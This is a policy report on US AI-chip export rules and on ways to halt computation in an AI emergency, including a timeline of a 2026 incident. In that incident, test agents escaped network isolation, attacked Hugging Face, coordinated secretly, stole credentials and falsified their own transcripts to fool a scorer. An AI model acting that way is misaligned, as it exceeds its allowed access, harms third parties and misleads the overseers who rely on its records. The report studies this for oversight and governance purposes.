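Buyers need time to find money and sellers, so the rush may start late. If deliveries doubled only in the last six of the 17 weeks, 46,000 chips would be delivered without a licence, 12,000 of them because of the rush. Tracking could reduce that total. If officials noticed the rise after two weeks and made the licence rule take effect a week after that, the 12,000 chips delivered in the last three weeks would need a licence. If the figures took five weeks to reach officials, the change would come too late to cover any deliveries.

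Even in a rush, buyers can't get more chips than sellers have available. When chips are scarce, a seller can double deliveries to one region only by using up its inventory or making other customers wait. The formula may also overestimate the harm, since BIS would have approved some of the sales anyway.

Deliveries will probably fall below normal after the deadline, because many buyers will already have the chips they need. A drop in the first few months is therefore weak evidence that the rule is working.

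### How fast each legal instrument works

Most US agencies have to propose a rule, invite comments and then wait before the final version takes effect. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from all of these steps, as BIS explains in Federal Register (2025). BIS often issues an interim final rule instead, which can take effect before it has considered any comments.

| Instrument | How soon it applies | Whom it reaches | Effect on the rush | Effect on lawful business |
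|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule | Usually months later, after comments and a final version | Everyone the final rule covers | Gives buyers the longest warning | Companies can point out mistakes first |
| Interim final rule with a delayed start | On a set date | Everyone it covers | Lets the rush continue until that date | Companies have time to prepare |
| Interim final rule effective on publication | Within days | Everyone it covers | Leaves time only for chips that are ready to ship | Companies have to stop or check sales at once |
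| Letter to a named firm | When the firm receives it, or on a date it sets | That firm only | Gives the firm's customers little or no warning | The firm loses sales that its rivals may still make |
| Exemption for goods in transit | Alongside a rule, often for about 30 days | Goods already on their way | Lets some more chips through | Carriers don't have to turn back |

BIS has given very different amounts of notice for its chip rules. In October 2023, it gave about a month's notice of tighter controls on China, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023). In November 2026, it gave three days' notice of its rule on remote access. The public has until 19 January 2027 to comment on that rule, two months after it took effect. An earlier comment period might have settled lawyers' disagreement over the rule's computing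 threshold before anyone had to comply.

Even a rule that applies within days may not surprise buyers. By July 2025, the United States was planning controls on AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. The Business Times reports that it shelved the draft after Malaysia objected. The licence requirement for the two countries came 16 months later. Buyers who know about a draft have a reason to hurry but no deadline, so their rush is probably weaker and longer than one before a known deadline.

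A letter to a supplier is harder for buyers to anticipate. The November 2026 rule lets BIS tell an individual company that it needs a licence to send specified items to certain people or places, according to WilmerHale. National Law Review adds that BIS can do this when there is an unacceptable risk that the items will be used in a restricted data centre or diverted to one. But if BIS writes to only one supplier, a suspicious buyer may turn to another.

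The US government used this direct approach to restrict Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip designed for China to comply with earlier export rules. On 9 April 2025, it told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the chip there. Chinese buyers had no official notice period in which to place more orders, but Nvidia was left with chips and purchase commitments for that market and took a $4.5 billion charge. The restriction stopped sales quickly, but the policy behind it lasted only about three months. In July, Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted.

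### Goods already on their way

A rule change could make it unlawful to deliver a chip that left the factory lawfully and is already on a plane. Exemptions for goods in transit prevent this. The November 2026 rule includes a conditional 30-day exemption, as Morrison Foerster explains.

An exemption for chips already in transit lets more through if deliveries have increased by the time the rule takes effect. In the illustrative example, if transport takes one week, 2,000 chips are normally in transit at any time. The exemption would let those 2,000 through if the rule took effect immediately, or 4,000 if its start were delayed and deliveries had already doubled.

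The wording of an exemption can limit abuse. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export restrictions expanded to more Chinese, Russian, other entities* describes a BIS exemption that covered only goods already on a carrier on 1 November to fill actual orders. Goods not exported by 2 December needed a licence. A seller could not use the exemption for stock without a buyer, or hold goods at a port indefinitely and still be exempt.

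### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule gave buyers a long time to react. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, to extend chip licensing worldwide and limit how much computing power many countries could import. Companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, 120 days after publication, according to BIS's *Advanced compute resources*. The Paypers' *BIS issues interim final rule* (2025) reports that chips already on a carrier that day under an existing exception had until 16 June to arrive.

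Gardizy and Liu, in *Nvidia, Oracle Race to Get AI Chips Out of U.S*, reported that Nvidia and cloud companies such as Oracle were hurrying to send chips and servers to data centres abroad before the deadline. An American cloud company that fills its own data centre early is not necessarily diverting chips, but it does reduce the number of future shipments that BIS could control.

Megaspeed also increased its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May, according to The Business Times. The newspaper does not give weekly figures, so the rush multiplier cannot be calculated. Megaspeed's total imports are also uncertain. The Business Times puts them at around $2 billion, while C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, gives $4.6 billion for 2022 to 2025.

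Trade data from that spring are consistent with a wider rush but don't prove one. 3DTested's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* cites an analyst who noticed in April that Taiwan's exports of likely AI chips to Malaysia were rising sharply. The analyst thought buyers might be trying to beat the deadline, or companies might be processing the goods in Malaysia before sending them elsewhere. The published data could not show which explanation was right because Taiwan's product codes put cheap laptops and expensive AI servers in the same category.

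Notebookcheck (2025) put Malaysia's GPU imports in the April quarter at about $5.33 billion, roughly an eighth of Nvidia's first-quarter sales. Analysts could not tell whether Malaysian companies were stocking up for their own data centres or passing chips on to China. Malaysia was building data centres quickly, so its imports would probably have grown even without the rule.

Megaspeed's six-week increase began around 3 April. If BIS had received monthly reports 15 days after each month's end, the April figures would have arrived on 15 May, the day of the deadline. Under the first-business-day reporting rule that BIS adopted for some exports in November 2026, they would have arrived on 1 May, leaving two weeks to act. Officials would still have had to decide whether the increase came from buyers rushing to beat the deadline or from a new data centre opening.

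On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the restriction that buyers had hurried to avoid never applied. Nvidia had lobbied against the rule and several foreign governments had objected to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promised a formal rescission and a replacement in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025).

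BIS stopped enforcing the rule with one press release but did not formally rescind it until 19 November 2026, 555 days after the announcement. In the meantime, companies had to work out which parts of the regulations still applied.

### The May 2026 guidance

The most serious uncertainty was about Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company whose ultimate parent was in China or another place under a US arms embargo, even if the company itself was in Singapore. The AI Diffusion Rule moved part of this requirement to a different section of the regulations. When BIS said it would not enforce the new rule, some exporters wondered whether the older requirement still applied.

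On 29 May 2026, an anonymous memo called "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Its author claimed that the administration had effectively removed the restrictions on Chinese companies' access to the most advanced chips. BIS published guidance two days later, on a Sunday, confirming that sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed a licence.

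BIS says no gap existed, because the requirement had applied continuously since 2023. Bloomberg reported that administration officials disagreed about this, and some privately believed their own policy had opened a loophole. The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026) also traces the loophole to the May 2025 announcement. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) more cautiously describes the problem as an ambiguity that the guidance resolved.

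BIS has a reasonable legal argument, since a press release does not normally repeal a regulation. But an exporter could have read a promise not to enforce any of the AI Diffusion Rule as covering the requirement that the rule had moved. If enough exporters read it that way, chips could have reached Chinese subsidiaries without a licence, whether or not the law allowed it. It is unclear how many exporters did.

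If BIS is right, companies that sold to Chinese subsidiaries without a licence may have broken the law, and Tech Times warns that they could be liable for sales going back to November 2023. If the requirement had lapsed, some of those sales may have been lawful.

Tech Times puts the possible gap at nearly 18 months, but only 383 days, or about 12 and a half months, separate the May 2025 announcement from the guidance. Asia Times (2026) calls it a one-year-old loophole, which fits the shorter figure.

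This kind of guidance can limit a rush to buy because it sets no future deadline. BIS said it was explaining a requirement that already existed, so hurrying to complete a sale would only have increased a company's legal risk. But BIS can't create a new restriction this way.

### The suspended affiliates rule

BIS also applied the Affiliates Rule before companies could react, then suspended it six weeks later. The rule extends Entity List restrictions to foreign companies that are at least 50% owned by listed companies. Listed owners' shares are added together, so the rule covers a company owned 30% by one listed firm and 20% by another (National Law Review, *BIS's 50% Rule*). It is meant to stop listed companies from buying through unlisted subsidiaries.

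The rule took effect on 29 September 2025, one day before its official publication, according to the Federal Register's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). Buyers therefore had almost no time to rush orders through. But the rule remained in force only until 9 November. The United States suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce, and China suspended new export controls on rare earths in exchange, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of Affiliates Rule expansion* (2025).

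When BIS suspended the rule, it set 10 November 2026 as the date the rule would return, so it did not have to draft a new one if the truce ended. This made the rule quick to reimpose, but it also gave affected buyers a year's notice, during which they could lawfully buy many goods.

As that date approached, companies did not know whether it would hold. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 23 September 2026 that the truce would continue until 10 January 2027, but BIS had not yet changed the rule's return date. National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) advised companies to keep preparing for November. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reports that BIS issued the extension on 5 November, five days before the restrictions were due to return.

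The rule was still suspended in December 2026. Its return may depend as much on trade talks as on what BIS learns about evasion. A deadline that moves with the talks could cause several smaller rushes, as buyers prepare each time for a restriction that may not come.

The suspension matters less for AI chips than for many other goods, because a Chinese-owned buyer still needs a licence for the most advanced chips even if its parent is not on the Entity List. Most sales to the five countries named in the November 2026 rule also need a licence. The Affiliates Rule would matter more if a listed company outside China bought through a subsidiary in a country without a licence requirement.

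### Notice or immediate effect

Companies want notice partly because they have to rewrite contracts, check who owns their customers and train staff. They also want a chance to influence a rule before it is final. TechNewsWorld's *Biden Bashed Over AI Diffusion Policy* quotes Nvidia's Ned Finkle complaining that the AI Diffusion Rule was "drafted in secret and without proper legislative review". The 120-day delay did not resolve that complaint, because it gave companies time to comply after BIS had made its main choices.

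Rules that take effect immediately can also harm companies that nobody suspects of smuggling. Holland & Knight warns that the November 2026 rule's stricter terms will immediately disrupt chip designers in some countries, including Israel, unless BIS has already approved them. A short transition for existing, well-documented orders could reduce that harm without letting new buyers place large orders.

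Latiff and Kok report in *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares slump* that shares in two Malaysian data centre infrastructure firms fell by nearly 20% on 17 November. The fall shows how much business investors expected the firms to lose, but not how much of the loss came from the short notice. A rule with a four-month delay would probably have lowered the share prices too, because investors would have expected the same restriction later.

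Repeated reversals can slow compliance even when BIS announces each change quickly, which adds to the case for stable rules beyond the evidence from share prices. Companies that expect officials to cancel or suspend a rule may put off the checks it requires. ArentFox Schiff (2025), a US law firm, also feared that the Affiliates Rule would remain in the regulations and confuse exporters, as the AI Diffusion Rule had.

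Supporters of fast enforcement reply that a notice period helps the buyers the rule is meant to stop. Head Topics' *US tightens AI chip export rules* reports that Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule, saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years. Malaysia also acted without notice in 2025, when its permit requirement took effect immediately, according to The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*.

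The argument for making rules take effect immediately is strongest for new shipments of powerful chips to high-risk buyers, because a chip that arrives before the rule applies can keep running for years. It is weaker for record-keeping duties and for established services that companies can't reorganise in three days. BIS can consult companies confidentially before issuing a rule, but a company that learns of the plan may be able to act on it before its competitors do.

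The November rule reflects this difference by applying to most new shipments at once but giving data centres that already serve restricted customers a 90-day grace period. The grace period avoids a sudden loss of service, but it could also cause another rush. A Chinese customer can't store unused hours of rented computing, but it can bring forward a training run and keep the finished model.

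## Halting computation in an AI emergency

Even a rule that takes effect in three days is too slow for an AI incident that lasts hours. During such an incident, officials have to find out which machines are running the harmful system and get somebody to stop them. Chip tracking can help with the first task by showing where the large clusters are and who operates them, but it can't show what a job on those chips is doing or stop it.

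### The July 2026 attack, day by day

The attack on Hugging Face is a good test of response time because OpenAI, Hugging Face and a group of outside investigators have all published detailed accounts. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own with software tools. OpenAI had tried to cut them off from the internet, but some reached it and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI gives the times, in UTC, in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

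| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to the test, but they advise that stopping it isn't required | 14 days before |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain protected data from a Hugging Face machine | 0 |
| 13 July, 00:54 | Last timed action against Hugging Face | 1.8 days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was behind it | 5 days |
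| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert warns OpenAI of unusual activity on its own systems | 8.3 days |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's staff begin stopping the test runs | 8.5 days |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | 9 days |
| 23 July | OpenAI's teams report that they have shut down all work with the model family | 12 days |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it | 14 days |
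| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version that it had missed | 18 days |

The recorded actions against Hugging Face took about 44 hours, mostly over a weekend. OpenAI began stopping runs almost a week after the last recorded action, and by then agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems.

The attack seems to have faded without anyone at OpenAI stopping it. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research group that tests AI models, about 1,200 agents shared an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack wound down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why they ended then. METR did not examine OpenAI's response, so the times of events after 13 July come from OpenAI alone.

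Two of the delays resulted from staff decisions. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's staff traced the suspicious activity to the right test but let the test continue. On 19 July, they took 5 hours and 34 minutes to get from the alert to the first shutdowns. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, and gained control of more of OpenAI's cloud systems.

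Finding every copy of the model took even longer. OpenAI owned the model and wanted to stop it, but needed ten days from the alert to shut down the last version. An outside official who knew where OpenAI's chips were probably would not have found that version sooner.

Stopping the model also didn't undo what it had already done. Responders had to rebuild a whole cluster and remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

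### Which records revealed the cause

Hugging Face found the intrusion in its own security logs, with the help of AI software that separates real warnings from daily noise. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the attack "earlier this week", so probably on Monday or later. Its analysts used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. They could reconstruct what the attacker had done, but they still didn't know which model had carried out the attack or who ran it.

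OpenAI found the answer on 20 July by comparing records with Hugging Face. OpenAI staff had discovered Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its clean-up, and its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

Three days earlier, on 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. If Hugging Face already had the server name and had passed it on, OpenAI could have made the connection that day.

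The agents' own records explained their behaviour but were less reliable. METR had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts because they thought the test's scoring system would read them. Investigators therefore also need logs that the agents can't alter. METR acknowledges in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that a full inquiry into the root causes of such an incident could take weeks or months. A narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

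### Whether chip location data would have helped

Chip location data would not have shortened any step that the two companies describe. OpenAI was using the chips lawfully, and nothing suggests that any of them moved, so even a location check every minute would have shown nothing unusual during the attack.

A list of who operates the large clusters might have helped a little in matching the attack to an operator. After Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, an official with such a list could have asked each operator to search its logs for the stolen credentials, and OpenAI would have been one of the first companies to call. But the list could also have misled the official. Hugging Face thought the attacker might be using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, perhaps on a cluster too small to be listed.

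Identifying the operator quickly can also matter for diplomacy. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier imagines the same attack coming from a Chinese company's model and concludes that it would have been an international crisis. For four days after the disclosure, no outsider could have ruled out that a Chinese company's model was responsible. Even a perfect record of chips in China would not have settled the question, since Chinese companies also rent chips abroad.

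### Monitoring what a job does

Workload monitoring means working out what kind of job chips are running from how they are used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. The most advanced rely on data cloud providers already collect, including chip-hours, power draw and network traffic. Software trained on such data has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But researchers have not systematically tested it against people who disguise their work, and it becomes less accurate when a job is spread over several providers.

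Even a perfect classifier of this kind would have missed the July attack. It would have correctly classified OpenAI's chips as running AI models, which was what OpenAI intended. The break-in differed from a permitted test in the text and commands that the agents produced, which power or network totals don't reveal.

A monitor that reads the agents' reasoning and commands is much better suited to the task. OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI is judging its own monitor, and by then it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had received one on 27 June.

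OpenAI has since changed its rule for deciding when to pause work. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor raising an alert. For the most severe alerts, staff should then pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If OpenAI meets both targets, a dangerous run would stop about an hour after the monitor flags it, compared with more than five and a half hours on 19 July. The rule will probably interrupt some harmless research too. In August 2026, OpenAI was still developing the tools to halt every run of a given type at once.

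### Four ways to stop the chips

The table compares the main ways to stop computation. The times start once somebody has decided to act, because the decision itself can take anything from minutes to months.

| Method | Who acts | What they need to know | Time to take effect | Side effects | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend a cloud account | Cloud provider | Which account runs the system | Minutes | Stops all the customer's work on that account | Available now |
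| Shut down a cluster | The cluster's operator | Which cluster, and where any other copies are | Minutes to hours | Stops other jobs, and may destroy unsaved work and evidence | Available now |
| Order a halt | A government with power over the company | Which company, and which model or cluster | Hours to days, or longer if the company resists | Can cut off many lawful users | Possible now, but the legal basis is disputed |
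| Let chip licences lapse | A licensing authority | Which chips to refuse | Half the licence period on average | Stops everything on those chips | Proposal |

Suspending an account works well against a small customer with one suspicious job. It is drastic for a major AI developer, whose account may also run products that millions of people use, so a provider would hesitate to do it on the basis of an unconfirmed tip. A suspended customer could also have accounts with other providers, or open new ones.

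The operator usually has the best information and can act fastest, but it has reasons to wait. A shutdown costs it money and delays its research, and staff who have seen many odd but harmless test results may expect another one. A government order can overcome the operator's reluctance, although officials will usually know less about the system.

According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic trained a classifier to block the use at issue and restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, 19 days after the directive.

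This order named the models and the people who could not use them, so the government didn't need to know where any chips were. It didn't require any chips to stop running. An order to halt a particular training run would have to name the run or the cluster, and officials would need somebody inside the company or the data centre to confirm that the run had stopped.

A broad halt could hinder the people responding to the attack. Hugging Face used AI on its own computers to analyse its logs, after the safety filters of commercial models had blocked requests containing the attacker's commands. If a government had stopped all large clusters that week, companies renting AI chips for the same kind of analysis would have lost access to them.

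### How quickly chip licences would run out

A time-limited chip licence is a digital permission that a chip needs to run and that expires unless an authority renews it. It is meant for cases where the operator refuses to stop or has lost control of the machines. The authority can halt the chips by letting their licences expire, which doesn't require sending a command that the operator could block.

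Suppose each licence lasts T days and the renewal dates are spread evenly, so that an equal number of licences expire every hour. If the authority refuses all renewals from a certain moment, the share of chips that have stopped after t days is

S = t / T, up to a maximum of 1.

With seven-day licences, half the chips stop after 3.5 days and all of them after seven. The table compares this with other licence terms. Its last column shows what happens if the authority's servers fail and can't renew licences for six hours.

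| Licence term | Half the chips stopped | All stopped | Stopped within 44 hours | Stopped by accident in a six-hour failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 6% | 0.8% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 26% | 3.6% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 100% | 25% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 100% | 100% |

The recorded activity against Hugging Face lasted 44 hours. If an authority had refused renewals from the moment of the break-in, seven-day licences would have left about three-quarters of the chips running when the activity ended. One-hour licences would have been fast enough, but any routine failure of the servers that issue them could then stop the world's AI chips within an hour. In any case, nobody knew whose chips to refuse until nine days after the break-in.

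Chips could avoid most accidental stops by renewing their licences early, but this would slow a deliberate halt. If each chip renews its seven-day licence when two days remain, a server failure of up to two days won't stop any chips. But when the authority starts refusing renewals, every chip will still have at least two days left, and half will still be running after 4.5 days.

The share of harm prevented can differ from the share of chips stopped. A large training run links thousands of chips that have to work in step. With seven-day licences, a run on 10,000 chips would lose about 60 in the first hour, which might interrupt the whole run. But AI agents can work on separate servers, so losing a few servers would barely affect the rest. An operator could also move the most important job to the chips with the most time left on their licences and keep it running for nearly seven days.

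Chip tracking would help most in deciding which licences to refuse. To stop one company's cluster without stopping a hospital's, the authority needs an up-to-date list of the chips in each cluster. If the chips belong to a cloud provider, the authority also needs the provider to identify the customer using them at that moment.

### How ready the hardware is

Nobody could use licences to stop the world's chips in December 2026. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would include licences that work offline and hardware caps on computation. They concede that some of their mechanisms are not ready, particularly those that require hardware changes.

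Ansari describes three designs for counting and limiting a chip's computation:

- Thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip would each check the licence. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would take up about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. No single block is critical, but the blocks have no protective enclosure.
- A separate processor in a tamper-proof case would supervise everything that enters or leaves the chip. It is easier to protect, but it is a single point of failure and might slow the chip down.
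- Software could use the performance counters that H100s already have. This is the cheapest design and the weakest against cheating, because the counters were built for finding faults.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such hardware, and another 4 years to get it into wide enough use. Rapid growth in the stock of chips might shorten the second period, but the old chips would keep running. If development began at the end of 2026 and took 18 months, and the stock of compute kept growing by a factor of 2.7 a year, about 235 million H100-equivalents would exist before the first licensed chip left the factory.

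### Abuse and single points of failure

A government that can stop chips can also threaten the people who depend on them. It could refuse renewals to win a trade dispute, punish a critic or help a favoured company. A foreign buyer would have to trust that government every week for as long as it owned the chips, which is a much greater commitment than answering a location check.

The June 2026 directive lends the objection some support. The Commerce Department did not publish it, and its legal basis is unstated, according to *The Law of Stop*. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process would probably take longer than an incident. As a compromise, officials could order a short halt immediately, but a court or an independent panel would have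 to approve any extension within a few days.

The licensing authority would also be an attractive target. It would sign licences with a secret key, and anyone who stole the key could issue licences for any chip. In the July attack, agents stole a signing key from one of OpenAI's internal services and used it to give themselves administrator access. A licensing authority should have much stronger protection than that service did, but its key would also be far more valuable to an attacker.

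The authority could divide the key so that, for example, three of five organisations must approve each batch of renewals. No thief or government could then issue licences alone. But if fewer than three organisations approved a batch in time, chips would stop by default. If chips were instead designed to stop only on command, they would keep running if the command didn't arrive.

### Distributed training and untracked chips

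A halt works only on chips that someone can locate. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated a developer who trains a large model across many small sites linked by ordinary internet connections. Newer algorithms let each site train its own copy of the model for a while before combining the results, which reduces the data exchange that is the usual objection to this method. A connection of 100 megabits per second can be enough, compared with the more than 400 gigabits per second carried by links inside a modern data centre.

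Rahman tested a 2025 proposal for an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require registration of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. In the simulation, each site stays within the registration threshold and the developer has up to two years.

| Size of training run (operations) | Sites | Hardware cost | Size of an equally good run in one data centre |
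|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The last column shows that the largest run would be much less useful than its total computation suggests. The copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and each small site has too little memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient. If a developer spent $3.8 billion this way, one data centre could train an equally good model with about a fifth of the computation. The figures come from a simulator that extrapolates beyond the published experiments, although Rahman thinks its assumptions are mostly pessimistic about distributed training.

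The 10^25 run is more worrying because it needs only 544 chips, which a modest smuggling ring could supply. The largest run, with 4,706 sites, would need about 75,000 H100s, but even that is only roughly a ninth of Epoch AI's central estimate for chips smuggled to China in 2024 and 2025.

In an emergency, officials would have to find all 34 sites or cut the connections between them. Shutting down half the sites would slow the training but might not end it, since some newer algorithms can tolerate losing part of the hardware. Rahman's countermeasures include chip tracking, rewards for informants, checks of companies' accounts, and registration rules that also count a cluster's memory. These measures are too slow for an incident that lasts hours but could work against a training run that lasts months.

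### Verifying an international pause

Barnett and Scher use "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means to stop training more powerful models on demand. They argue that countries should build it before they agree on whether to use it. If several governments did agree to stop, each would have to show the others that it had done so.

A complete shutdown is the easiest kind of pause to check, because a data centre that is switched off uses little electricity and inspectors can read the meter. Checking that a working data centre is running only permitted jobs is much harder. Ansari notes that power use alone can't separate AI training from, say, a climate simulation, and that no published study shows how often monitoring power use would raise false alarms. A small training run can also go unnoticed in a large site's total power use. For example, training the language model BLOOM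 drew an average of only 150 kilowatts.

Scher and Thiergart suggest accounting for chip-hours instead. The data centre declares every job, inspectors check a sample by rerunning parts of it, and the operator then shows that the unaccounted chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. If an H100 completes 400 trillion useful operations a second, a run of 10^25 operations would need about 6.9 million chip-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s could finish it in 29 days, but if inspectors can account for 95% of the site's chip-hours, the run would take about 19 months on the remaining 5%.

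Inspections every few months could therefore be frequent enough at one large site. But if 20 such sites could work together, the same unverified 5% at each would again be enough for a forbidden run in 29 days. Re-running samples also requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, and none exists yet. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors could start visiting sites and counting chips immediately, while most of the more technical methods need years of research.

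One of Scher and Thiergart's more promising ideas is to limit how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. The limit would let a model answer questions in text but prevent the group from joining a larger training run. Rahman's results make this harder, because the limit now has to be well below 100 megabits per second to be safe. Scher and Thiergart thought minor changes to existing equipment would be enough to enforce a limit, so inspectors might still introduce a stricter one fairly soon.

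None of these checks would stop a dangerous model that already exists. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that containing such a model means restricting all the hardware that could run it, which is much harder than restricting training. If the model can do AI research, it might also help produce better models without another large training run. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping a model's weights inside one secure data centre and monitoring everything that runs there. The July attack suggests that inspectors would have to check the data centre's connections just as carefully. The agents broke into Hugging Face from OpenAI's own machines, though there is no sign that they copied OpenAI's weights to another company.
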